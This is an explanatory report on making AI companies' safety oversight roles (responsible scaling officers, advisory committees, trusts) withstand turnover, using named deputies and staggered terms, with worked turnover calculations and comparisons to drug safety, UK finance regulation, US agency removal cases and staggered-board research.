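# Designing AI safety oversight roles to withstand personnel turnover

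## Oversight roles in AI companies and what is lost when the holder changes

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and who decides what to do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It lists abilities that could lead to such harm, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI tests its models for these abilities and commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model that has one.

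Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies, and say the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

An AI company needs people to read the safety test results, judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and hear from employees who think the company is breaking its own policy. An oversight role is a post or committee seat whose holder has a duty under a safety framework or law to review, approve, advise on or report safety decisions. Holders change, sometimes at short notice, but the duties are supposed to continue.

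### Three kinds of oversight role

The simplest arrangement is a single officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives this role to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member who is responsible for carrying out the policy and must approve certain development and release decisions. This makes responsibility clear, but decisions that need the RSO's approval have to wait for one person.

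An internal advisory committee spreads the work over several people. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence on a model's risks and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee then decides.

A board committee or an outside trust is further from management. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had used its authority to delay model releases, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees come from outside the company. When Anthropic announced that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined the trust, it said that trustees own no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. Existing trustees choose new ones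 in consultation with the company.

What happens after a holder leaves depends a good deal on who picks the successor. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair, so the group reviews the decisions of the people who choose its members. Anthropic's trustees mostly choose their own successors.

### Four ways a holder leaves

*Resignation* lets the holder choose when to leave. A notice period usually gives the company some weeks to find a successor and gives the holder time to write down what they know. Someone who resigns in protest also knows something the board would want to hear, though the board may never ask. A promise of silence in a severance agreement can keep a former safety officer quiet for years. Anthropic commits not to impose non-disparagement terms that would keep former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

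When a company dismisses the holder of an oversight role, it chooses the timing. The holder often loses access to documents and systems the same day and has little reason to help the successor. Any handover that depends on goodwill or a notice period fails in this case. Dismissal also affects the successor, who will have a view on why the post became vacant.

*Reassignment* within the company loses less knowledge than a departure, because the former holder can still answer questions. But a chief executive can use it to remove an inconvenient officer without outsiders noticing, by moving them to a better-paid job elsewhere in the company. There is no departure or farewell post, and the officer's job title may not change for some months.

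*Abolition* of the post leaves no successor. The duties pass to several people or to nobody, and a rule that "the officer must approve" no longer refers to anyone. Abolition can be hard to tell from reassignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. It also carried the company's reply that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leads all reported to its head of safety. Both sides described much the same reporting lines but disagreed over whether the team still existed.

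### What a change of holder can cost

The **power to decide** is lost first. Suppose Anthropic's RSO leaves on a Friday and a release needs approval on Monday. Read literally, the policy leaves nobody who can approve it. Amending the policy would not help, because the chief executive and the RSO propose changes together before the board approves them. In practice, the company would name an acting officer over the weekend, choosing a safety reviewer under time pressure with a launch waiting.

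At OpenAI, an empty committee would have the opposite effect. Under OpenAI's rules, leadership can decide without the SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster", so if every member left at once, releases could go ahead without the group's advice. Depending on the default in the rules, a vacancy can therefore block a needed decision, including an urgent protective one, or let through a release that nobody has reviewed. Whoever drafts the rules should choose that default deliberately.

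Giving a power to more than one post also helps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that ties the company's practices to new legal duties, allows the SAG, five named officers or the executive leadership to propose updates to it, so no single departure stops that process.

The loss of **knowledge** is harder to notice. A successor most needs the reasoning behind past decisions, such as why the company judged one test result reassuring and another worrying, which safeguard was a compromise, and what the last holder planned to revisit. Safety frameworks rely heavily on this kind of judgment. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than the company would like.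 A new officer who knows only the conclusion cannot tell how close the call was or what would have changed it.

The policy text also changes. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Three of those five reworded the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize". Someone who took part in the discussions knows which interpretations the company considered and rejected. The changelog records some of this but leaves out much of it.

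OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. In principle, this is better than relying on memory, but how useful the records are to a newcomer depends on how frankly people wrote them.

**Independence** can disappear even if no rule changes. Suppose the chief executive dismisses an officer for refusing to approve a release and replaces them with a manager from the product team. The new officer has the same title and powers, but owes the job to the person they are supposed to check and knows why their predecessor was dismissed. This puts pressure on them to approve releases even if nobody tells them to. Short terms can have a similar effect. SAG members serve for one year and the company's leadership decides whether to reappoint them, so members who want to stay have a reason to keep the leadership content.

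Losing knowledge makes this worse, because a newcomer who doesn't understand the file often has to ask the teams whose work is under review.

Outsiders lose **visibility**, since boards, regulators and the public may rely on a post without noticing that it has changed hands. For example, Anthropic's change log gives the date of every version and explains most of the changes, but it does not name the RSO. A reader can follow small changes in the wording of a threshold without learning that a different person now applies it.

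Changes in oversight roles sometimes become public by accident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported on a public job listing for someone to lead the technical side of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had filled the job internally, there might have been no listing to report.

All four losses are worst under key-person dependence, where a function works only while one particular person performs it. Investors know this problem from chief executives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's filing for its share sale listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business. A safety function can have the same weakness without anyone writing it down. A post may have a job description, a budget and a place on the organisation chart,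 and still work only because the chief executive listens to the current officer, or because that officer remembers what the company promised two years ago.

### Six mechanisms

Organisations in other fields have long dealt with departures, mostly through six mechanisms. The table pairs each with the loss it mainly addresses.

| Mechanism | What it is | Main loss it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
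| Named deputy | A person designated in advance, with authority and access, to act when the holder cannot | Power to decide |
| Staggered terms | Fixed terms of committee members that end at different dates | Knowledge, independence |
| Quorum and recorded dissent | A minimum number of members for a valid decision; a written statement of any disagreement, which goes to whoever reviews the decision | Independence, knowledge |
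| Handover briefing | A required transfer of documents, open matters and reasoning to the incoming holder | Knowledge |
| Role-combination limit | A rule that one person may not hold certain posts at the same time | Independence |
| Change-of-holder notice | A required message to a board or regulator that a role has a new holder or none | Visibility |

The pairings are rough, and some mechanisms that help in one row do harm in another. A quorum protects independence by stopping two friendly members from approving a release in the name of a committee of six, but it also leaves a committee with too many empty seats unable to decide anything. A deputy can sign when the officer is gone, but a deputy chosen by the chief executive may be more willing to sign than the officer was.

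### An invented company

An invented company, simple enough to calculate with, helps put numbers on these trade-offs. It has one safety officer, who must approve every major release, and a safety committee of six, which studies the evidence and votes on a recommendation. The chief executive appoints all seven and can replace any of them at any time. The company starts with none of the six mechanisms. The example borrows the single officer from Anthropic and the leadership-appointed committee from OpenAI, but leaves out the board committee and the trust that stand behind them in the real companies.

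Suppose each of the seven has a one-in-five chance of leaving the role in a given year, for any of the four reasons, independently of the others. This rate is illustrative, not an estimate for any real developer. The chance that all seven are still in their roles after a year is 0.8^7, or about 21%, so the company has at least one change to deal with in roughly four years out of five. The officer has about a 33% chance of staying five years. The committee looks sturdier, since it loses three or more of its six members in only about one year in ten.

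A committee of six protects the company much less than that last figure suggests, because the figure assumes that members leave independently. Real departures come in clusters. A reorganisation or a quarrel over one release can remove several people together, and here one person has the power to replace all seven in an afternoon.

### Enforcement and entrenchment

Any rule for continuity binds a company only as far as someone can enforce it. In the invented company, the chief executive could promise to name a deputy and then not do so, without consequence. Real safety frameworks are only partly different. Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework, and companies can rewrite voluntary commitments. Williams and Freund recount that the February 2026 version dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. They came to think that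 candour about this was better than a promise the company would not have kept. That is a fair point, but the company could also drop a rule about deputies or handovers in its next revision.

Boards, outside reviewers and public authorities can act as checks on AI companies. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leadership. Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. That is a reason to put continuity rules in the policy, since such a reviewer is much less able to assess unwritten customs. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

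The enforcers' power can also depend on who stays. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, the LTBT can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, while a founder-owned company will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. On that reading, founders' departures would change who can enforce the safety policy.

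The other difficulty is that measures that provide continuity preserve bad oversight as well as good. An officer who approves everything will train a deputy to do the same and leave records in which every past decision looks sound. Fixed terms protect lazy committee members from the chief executive as well as stubborn ones. Trustees who pick their successors are hard for the company to capture, but if they share a blind spot, they may well pass it on.

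Whoever designs such a role has to provide a way to remove a poor holder, and has to expect that a chief executive will be tempted to use it on a good one. OpenAI leans towards easy replacement. Terms last one year, members can be reappointed for continuity, and the chair is expected to rotate. At Anthropic, when a complaint about a breach of the policy concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one of the people who receive it must be a board member. Staff can therefore bypass a bad officer, but the rule doesn't specify who is responsible for replacing that officer.

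## Named deputies

A deputy named in advance can take over as soon as the holder of an oversight role is unable to act, so the chief executive does not get to pick a replacement while a launch is waiting.

Acting officers, delegates and co-holders can look the same as deputies on an organisation chart. An acting officer does the same work as a deputy, but the company picks that person after the post falls vacant, when it already knows which decisions are pending. A delegate handles particular tasks for the holder, such as checking one type of test, and has no power to take over the rest. A deputy can decide only while the holder is absent, but a co-holder has the full power of the post all the time, so a manager refused by one co-holder can try the other.

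### What a deputy needs

A deputy needs a written mandate that lists the decisions the deputy may make, says what counts as an absence, and names who declares one. Without it, a product team that dislikes a refusal can argue that the deputy had no power to refuse.

The deputy also needs access to test results, internal reports and systems before the officer leaves. A deputy who has to request access after the officer is dismissed may wait days for the teams whose work is under review to grant it.

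A deputy's regular involvement is easy to neglect, because nothing goes wrong without it until the holder leaves. A deputy who sits in on reviews and takes real decisions while the holder is on holiday will find the gaps in the arrangement when little is at stake. The deputy also picks up some of the holder's reasoning, though not enough to replace a written handover.

Finally, the deputy should have a different line manager from the holder. A deputy who works for the holder will probably take the same side in disputes, and will lose the role too if a reorganisation breaks up the holder's team. If both report to one executive, that executive can replace both. In a small company every reporting line may end at the chief executive, in which case the board would have to appoint the deputy.

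### The back-up in European drug safety

A company that sells medicines in the EU must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV). Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of a medicine's side effects once patients are using it. The QPPV is one individual who is responsible for the company's whole monitoring system and is available to regulators around the clock. Few jobs in other industries are as similar to that of a single AI safety officer.

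The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) requires each company to keep a master file describing its monitoring system. The file must describe the back-up arrangements that apply when the QPPV is absent and show that the QPPV has enough authority over the system to do the job.

Under the version of the official guidance that Romania's medicines agency adopted (ANM, 2013), regulators should be able to reach the back-up through the QPPV's own contact details, and the QPPV should make sure the back-up has all the information the role requires. Separately from this back-up arrangement, the QPPV may delegate specific tasks to trained people, but must supervise them, document the delegation and keep an overview of the safety of every product.

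According to Drug Information Association training slides, the older EU guidance required companies to give notice of a back-up procedure but did not define the role of a deputy QPPV. The current regulation still requires "arrangements" rather than a name, so the file could describe a procedure without identifying anyone.

The *Guidance on qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance* from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, allows companies no temporary exemption from the duty to have a QPPV.

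The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), which has applied in full since 12 February 2026, tightened the rules on subcontractors and audits but did not change the back-up provision. A wider package of pharmaceutical law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). It will apply from 2028, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, and the Commission will adopt more detailed acts in the meantime. Those acts could change the wording on back-ups.

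A QPPV mostly monitors and reports, while public authorities decide whether a medicine may go on sale. The back-up is therefore unlikely to face an executive pressing for quick approval of a launch. The drug rules are good evidence that companies can keep a one-person safety role covered, but weaker evidence of how a deputy behaves under commercial pressure.

### The 12-week rule in UK finance

Since 2016 the UK has made named senior managers at financial firms personally accountable for parts of the business, under a regime that reached the whole sector in stages, ending in 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run the regime. A person normally needs a regulator's approval before taking one of these senior posts, so firms need a lawful way to cover the gap when a manager leaves without warning.

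The FCA handbook section *The 12-week rule* lets a firm put an unapproved person in the post for less than 12 weeks in any 12-month period, if the absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. This stand-in is an acting officer rather than a named deputy, because the firm may choose the person after the vacancy arises. The rule is useful here mainly for the limits the regulators have put on such appointments.

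The firm must make sure that the stand-in is fit and proper for the role. The twelve-week limit applies to the whole absence, so if one person covers ten weeks, a second can cover only two more. The firm cannot use the rule for a departure it foresaw. The rule covers sudden illness and a manager who resigns and stops work at once, but not an agreed retirement date or the end of a fixed-term contract, since the firm had time to get a successor approved.

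The regulators require a firm to give certain "prescribed responsibilities" to a particular senior manager. When that manager is absent, the firm should move these responsibilities to another approved senior manager and may not give them to an unapproved stand-in. An AI company could similarly let the deputy run the safety officer's daily work while someone the board has already vetted handles release approvals.

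The rule changed on 24 April 2026. Before then, a firm had to find a candidate, apply and receive approval within the 12 weeks, and many could not because approval took so long. Around 40% of respondents to a 2023 discussion paper disagreed that the rule gave firms enough help, according to *Times up reforming the 12 week rule under SMCR*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the median decision took 62 days in the winter of 2024–25, which left about three weeks of the 84 days to find a candidate and complete the application.

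Firms now have 12 weeks to submit the application, and the stand-in may stay until the regulator decides. In one of the handbook's examples, a firm applies after five weeks, withdraws its candidate two weeks later, proposes a new one after two more weeks and waits eight weeks for approval. The stand-in serves for 17 weeks. The median decision time has fallen to 28 days.

Several firms asked for 24 to 26 weeks, and smaller ones in particular said recruitment takes that long. Both regulators refused. The PRA argued that a longer period could come to seem normal and weaken succession planning. The FCA responded to the concern about slow recruitment in its *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), saying that a firm can apply within the 12 weeks for approval of an interim candidate.

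Both regulators expect firms to keep an up-to-date succession plan for every senior manager. A firm with a good plan almost has a named deputy, but the plan itself gives nobody authority or access until the post is empty.

### How much time a deputy covers

The invented company from the previous section has one safety officer, who must approve every major release. Suppose officers now stay 18 months on average and the company takes 4 months to replace one. The post is then empty for 4 of every 22 months, which is 18% of the time, or about 66 days a year. The numbers are illustrative, though 4 months is close to what a UK firm would need if it applied in the twelfth week and waited 28 days for approval.

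If a deputy stays and leaves with the same odds as the officer, and independently of the officer, both are missing 18% of 18% of the time, which is about 3%, or 12 days a year. The company would then have nobody who can approve a release about once in five years, for 2 months on average, compared with 4 months in every 22 without a deputy.

A deputy makes less difference if people stay longer. With the one-in-five yearly chance of leaving used earlier, the post would be empty about 7% of the time without a deputy and about 0.5% with one.

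This calculation depends heavily on its least realistic assumption, that the officer and the deputy leave independently. A dispute that ends with the officer's resignation may well involve the deputy too. Suppose that the deputy also leaves in one in four of the officer's departures, and that the company needs 4 months to replace them both. In those cases the deputy covers none of the vacancy. In the other three-quarters the deputy is missing 18% of the time, as before. The share of time with nobody in place is then 18% × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18), or about 7%. If they leave together in half of the officer's departures, it is about 11%. The company would then do slightly better with no deputy and a search that took 2 months instead of 4, which would leave the post empty 2/20 of the time, or 10%.

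Like a dispute, an illness that spreads through an office can remove a manager and the obvious stand-in at about the same time. In spring 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the FCA let firms cover an absent senior manager for up to 36 weeks instead of 12, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Conduct Regulator Extends Absence Cover Under Senior Managers Regime* (2020).

Promoting the deputy causes a different problem. The deputy is often the best candidate for the officer's job, and promotion fills that post at once but empties the deputy's. The company still has two people to find and keep, so if every search takes 4 months, both posts are still empty 3% of the time. But every vacancy now ends up in the deputy's post, which is empty 33% of the time instead of 18%, so the company has an officer without cover about 30% of the time.

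A company with an officer but no deputy will probably search less urgently, because the officer is already signing approvals. If finding a deputy takes 8 months, the share of time with nobody in either role rises to between 9% and 10%, unless the company speeds up its search once the officer leaves too.

| Arrangement in the invented company | Time with nobody to decide | Days a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
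| No deputy | 18% | 66 |
| Deputy who leaves independently | 3% | 12 |
| Deputy who leaves with the officer one time in four | 7% | 26 |
| Deputy who leaves with the officer every other time | 11% | 39 |
| Deputy always promoted, 8-month search for the next one | 9–10% | 35 |

Having a different line manager for the deputy makes it less likely that the company loses both people over one quarrel. The promotion figures also suggest that a company should start looking for a new deputy on the day the old one is promoted.

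### Objections

A single officer is easy to hold responsible, and naming a deputy may make that harder. After a bad decision, the officer can point out that the deputy knew about it, and the deputy can say they were only covering. The usual answer is that only one of them has the power at any moment and that there is a record of which one. UK regulators have gone further. Since April 2026, they have also applied their conduct rules for senior managers to unapproved stand-ins. One firm objected that it was unreasonable to hold an interim appointee to the same standard as a permanent one. The PRA replied that it already considers how long a person has been in the role.

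A chief executive who wants a release that the officer has refused could put the officer on leave and ask the deputy to approve it. The written authority should therefore let only the officer or the board declare an absence, and should send to the board any release that the officer has refused. UK finance offers some protection for the person on leave, because a senior manager whose firm has kept the job open does not need fresh approval on returning (Radmore, 2021, *FCA and PRA make new accountability rules for long term absence*).

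A deputy who is loyal to management is a harder problem, because the officer becomes easier to dismiss. If nobody else can approve a release, firing the officer also stops the launch, which gives a stubborn officer some protection. The officer loses that protection if a compliant deputy can approve the release instead. Tests of character won't help much, since in UK finance the firm itself judges whether its stand-in is fit and proper.

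It helps to have the board choose the deputy early, before anyone knows which release they will have to judge. The company can also let the deputy block any release and approve urgent safety fixes from the first day, but require a board member's signature to approve a new model. Management would then gain little by replacing the officer with the deputy. The signature requirement would slow some harmless launches, but that seems acceptable for a few months.

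A deputy can be an existing employee who does the role part-time, which reduces the cost that small teams object to. A developer with five safety staff cannot keep one of them in reserve, but someone from the security or legal team could attend the main reviews and read the files, which might take a day a week.

Drug companies can also hire a deputy from an outside firm. The EU guidance lets a company subcontract even the QPPV role, although the company stays fully responsible, and PharmaLex's *Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance (QPPV)* advertises a deputy as a service. This would be harder for an AI developer, which would have to give an outsider standing access to unreleased models and confidential test results. An outside firm that hopes to renew its contract also has a reason to keep management happy.

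## Fixed and staggered committee terms

A committee can carry on when one member leaves, so it needs a deputy less than a single officer does, but it is more exposed to whoever appoints its members. In the hypothetical company, the chief executive can replace all six members of the safety committee in an afternoon. Rules about terms of office are the usual way to prevent this.

A fixed term lasts a set length of time, after which the seat comes up for a new appointment. Staggered terms end on different dates, so only some seats come up at once. If a term is renewable, the appointer may give the seat to the same person again. If a member is protected from removal, the appointer may dismiss them before the term ends only for stated reasons, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. Lawyers call this removal "for cause". A member without this protection serves at will.

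Staggering terms does little unless members are also protected from removal, because a chief executive who can dismiss them at will need not wait for their terms to end. If protected members have no fixed term, they can stay as long as they like, and the company has no way to replace one who is merely mediocre.

### The committee of six

Suppose the invented company protects its committee members from removal, and a chief executive who wants friendlier members decides to reappoint nobody. If all six members have one-year terms that end together, the chief executive can replace the whole committee within a year. If they have three-year terms and two seats come up each year, the chief executive fills two seats at the first renewal date and two more at the second, which makes four of the six. Gaining a majority takes between one and two years, depending on how soon the first renewal date falls.

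The committee also retains some institutional memory, because just after each renewal date it has two new members, two who have served for one year and two who have served for two.

Resignations disrupt this schedule. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, higher than the one in five used earlier. The chance that exactly four of the six leave is 15 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7², or 6.0%. The chance is 1.0% for five and 0.1% for all six, so four or more leave in about 7% of years, regardless of their terms.

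A determined chief executive doesn't need that many resignations, because some seats come up for renewal anyway. With three-year terms, the majority can change by the first renewal date if two of the four members whose seats are not yet up leave. If that date is a full year away, the chance of this is about 35%.

| Terms | Seats up each year | Time to a new majority if nobody resigns | Chance of a new majority by the first renewal date if 30% leave each year |
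| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year, ending together | 6 | Up to 12 months | 100% |
| Two years, staggered | 3 | 12–24 months | 66% |
| Three years, staggered | 2 | 12–24 months | 35% |
| Six years, staggered | 1 | 36–48 months | 16% |

Two-year and three-year terms take equally long to produce a new majority, but two-year terms leave the committee split three to three after the first renewal date. Six-year terms offer much less protection than they appear to, because at this rate of resignation the chief executive would have a majority by the second renewal date 70% of the time, two years earlier than through expiring terms alone.

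Longer, staggered terms also ease the pressure that reappointment puts on members. On a committee with one-year terms, such as OpenAI's SAG, every member is always within a year of needing reappointment. On a six-member committee with staggered three-year terms, only two members are.

The rules also have to cover seats that fall vacant early. A replacement should serve only the rest of the departing member's term. If four members leave in one year and each replacement starts a new three-year term, all four terms will end together three years later. It also helps if the board fills these vacancies, because the chief executive then gains less by driving members to resign.

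### Protection from removal in US agencies

The United States has used staggered terms for its regulators for more than a century, and recent court cases have tested how much those terms depend on protection from removal.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party, according to *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn. By statute, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

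The Federal Trade Commission's staggered terms are meant to spread appointments over seven years, but all of its Democratic members left within about two months of President Trump taking office in January 2025. The commission had three Democrats and two Republicans when he took office, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). He named a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, followed custom and resigned her seat a few weeks later. In March he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

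Slaughter sued, and a lower court ordered her reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, then ruled against her six to three in June 2026. It held that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. The president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

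The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, is probably among them. Its five commissioners serve five-year terms, with one term ending each June. A new president who waited for terms to expire would not have appointed a majority until the third year in office. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, noted that no earlier president had tried to take control of the agencies that regulate nuclear energy, product safety and labour relations. The fixed terms had lasted partly because presidents chose to respect them.

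The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has so far kept its protection. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, with one ending every two years, so a president who waited for terms to expire would need more than one four-year presidential term to appoint a majority. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038, over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. Sherman reported that removing her could give Trump a majority of his own appointees.

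A lower court's order kept Cook in her post while she sued. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place, on the narrow ground that the president had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. The majority held that she was entitled to at least an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so.

The majority did not fully define "cause". It said whether a reason qualifies depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The main issue is whether the person is unfit for the post or the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. The majority reasoned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would bear that in mind when voting.

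The White House then set up a committee to consider the allegations. Its members were Trump's top economic adviser and two other officials he had chosen. Cook declined through her lawyers to attend its December hearing, calling the outcome predetermined, as ABC News reported in *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the powers of the US president and does not stop a private company from protecting a committee through its charter or the members' contracts. The Cook and Slaughter cases are still useful for drafting that protection. Cook has kept her seat for more than 15 months since Trump tried to remove her, while Slaughter spent most of a similar period out of office and then lost her case. A company's rules should therefore say that a member keeps the seat until the dispute is over. If the allegation is a leak, the company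 could suspend the member's access to sensitive files in the meantime.

The rules should also name a judge whom the chief executive does not control, such as a panel of independent directors. Otherwise the chief executive can appoint a panel of subordinates, hold a hearing and keep much the same power.

Applied to a company, the Court's reasoning in Slaughter's case is a good argument that a chief executive must be able to dismiss managers who run part of the business, because the chief executive answers for their decisions. The argument is weaker for a committee that only advises, since the chief executive can overrule its advice without dismissing anyone. A committee that can block a release is a harder case, and the board would need some power to remove its members.

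### Turnover at central banks

Data on central banks make it possible to compare the terms written in law with how long people actually stay. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries for independence over four decades and counted how often each country changed its governor. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, the legal scores had no clear relation to inflation, but frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation.

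This suggests that a legal term of office gives a governor little protection where governors are expected to leave when the government changes. The evidence that turnover causes inflation is weaker, because governments also dismiss governors after inflation has risen. Low turnover doesn't necessarily show independence either, since a governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may keep the job for decades. An AI company could check its own committee by counting early departures and seeing whether they tend to follow refusals.

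### The dispute over staggered corporate boards

The largest body of research on staggered terms concerns corporate boards. On a staggered board, directors typically serve three-year terms and shareholders elect a third of them each year. A hostile bidder must therefore win votes at two annual meetings to replace a majority, just as the chief executive needs two renewal dates in the committee of six. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

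Researchers have mostly measured the effect by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. In a 2003 draft of *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, Bebchuk and Cohen found that staggered boards were associated with a market value about 6% lower at the median. To test whether weak companies were more likely to choose such boards, they controlled for each company's value in 1990. Staggered boards in 1990 were still associated with lower values in 1995–2002, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper.

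Bebchuk and Cohen (2005) also reported that staggered boards set up in company charters, which shareholders cannot amend on their own, were more strongly linked to lower company value than the roughly 10% set up in bylaws, which shareholders can amend. This fits their explanation, because shareholders who can amend the bylaws can also remove the protection that staggered terms give directors. Staggered terms would give members of a safety committee similarly weak protection if they were set in a framework that the chief executive can rewrite.

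*Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2013) reached a different result by following the same companies over time, using a comprehensive sample for 1978–2011. Companies with staggered boards had lower values than others, but a company's value tended to rise after it adopted a staggered board and fall after it dropped one. Cremers, Litov and Sepe concluded that low-value companies were more likely to adopt staggered boards. The published article, *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (2017), reported no sign of harm overall, and gains both for companies engaged in innovation and for those where relationships with partners such as large customers mattered more.

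Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon, in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, reproduced both results using data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013, but neither remained statistically significant under further tests. The loss in value was no longer significant once they accounted for other takeover defences, which companies with staggered boards often have too. The gain depended on a method that treats each company's unmeasured characteristics as constant for 23 years, and it lost significance when they split the period in two. They concluded that staggered boards help some companies and harm others, with no significant effect on average.

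Changes imposed by law are better evidence, because the companies affected did not choose them. In 1990 Massachusetts required companies incorporated there to have staggered boards and made it difficult to opt out. Daines, Li and Wang (2021) found in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* that the law led to higher company value, more research spending and more patents. The gains were concentrated in innovative companies.

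Two Delaware court rulings, issued within weeks of each other, provided contrary evidence. One weakened staggered boards and the other restored their strength. *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang) compared share prices after the two rulings and found evidence that investors thought staggered boards reduced value. The results of the two tests may differ partly because of the companies involved, since a young research company has more to lose from impatient shareholders than a mature one.

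AI developers look more like the innovative Massachusetts companies, but the research is only indirect evidence about safety committees. Share prices and patents don't measure how well anyone oversees risk, and the threat in these studies is a hostile bidder rather than a chief executive who wants to move quickly. The studies' most useful result for committee design is the difference between charters and bylaws.

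### Entrenchment and the choice of appointer

Critics of staggered boards build on an idea Henry Manne published in the 1960s. If managers run a company badly, its share price falls and someone can buy the company and replace them, which gives managers a reason to run it well. Staggered terms weaken this threat. On a safety committee, they could similarly protect members who approve everything or have stopped keeping up with the research.

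The usual reply is that the effect of staggered terms depends on who appoints the members. Shareholders elect corporate directors, so a staggered board shields directors from the people they are supposed to serve. A safety committee reviews the chief executive's decisions, and staggered terms are meant to shield it from the chief executive.

Staggered terms give less protection if the chief executive also appoints the members, because a chief executive who wants a weaker committee can wait and gain a friendly majority after two renewal dates. The delay still helps in a dispute over one release, which will usually end long before the second renewal date.

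If the board appoints the committee's members, staggering their terms protects them from the chief executive and from sudden changes on the board. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mostly choose their own successors, so a limit on how long any trustee may serve would matter more there than staggered terms.

The delay also hinders reform. A board that finds its committee has been approving releases without proper scrutiny would have to wait one to two years to replace a majority. To avoid the wait, it could keep the power to dissolve the whole committee, but only by a large majority and with written reasons. The chief executive should have no such power. A company could also make the protection expire unless the board renews it. Researchers who studied the Massachusetts law suggested something similar in a Harvard Business School working paper, according to FEI Daily's *Staggered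 Boards Energize the Young, Bury the Old*. They proposed pairing staggered corporate boards with clauses that phase them out as companies mature.

### How long a term should be

A 14-year term suits a central bank because its main task changes slowly. An expert in testing AI models can fall behind within a year, which seems to favour short terms.

But a fast-changing field also makes institutional memory more valuable. Someone who joined a committee for three years when Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023 would have worked under nearly all nine versions and could explain why the wording changed. A member who joined for a year in August 2026 would have had to work out the reasons from the documents.

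Very long terms add little if people leave often. At the 30% rate used above, about a third of members would complete a three-year term, one in eight would complete a six-year term, and fewer than one in a hundred would complete a 14-year term.

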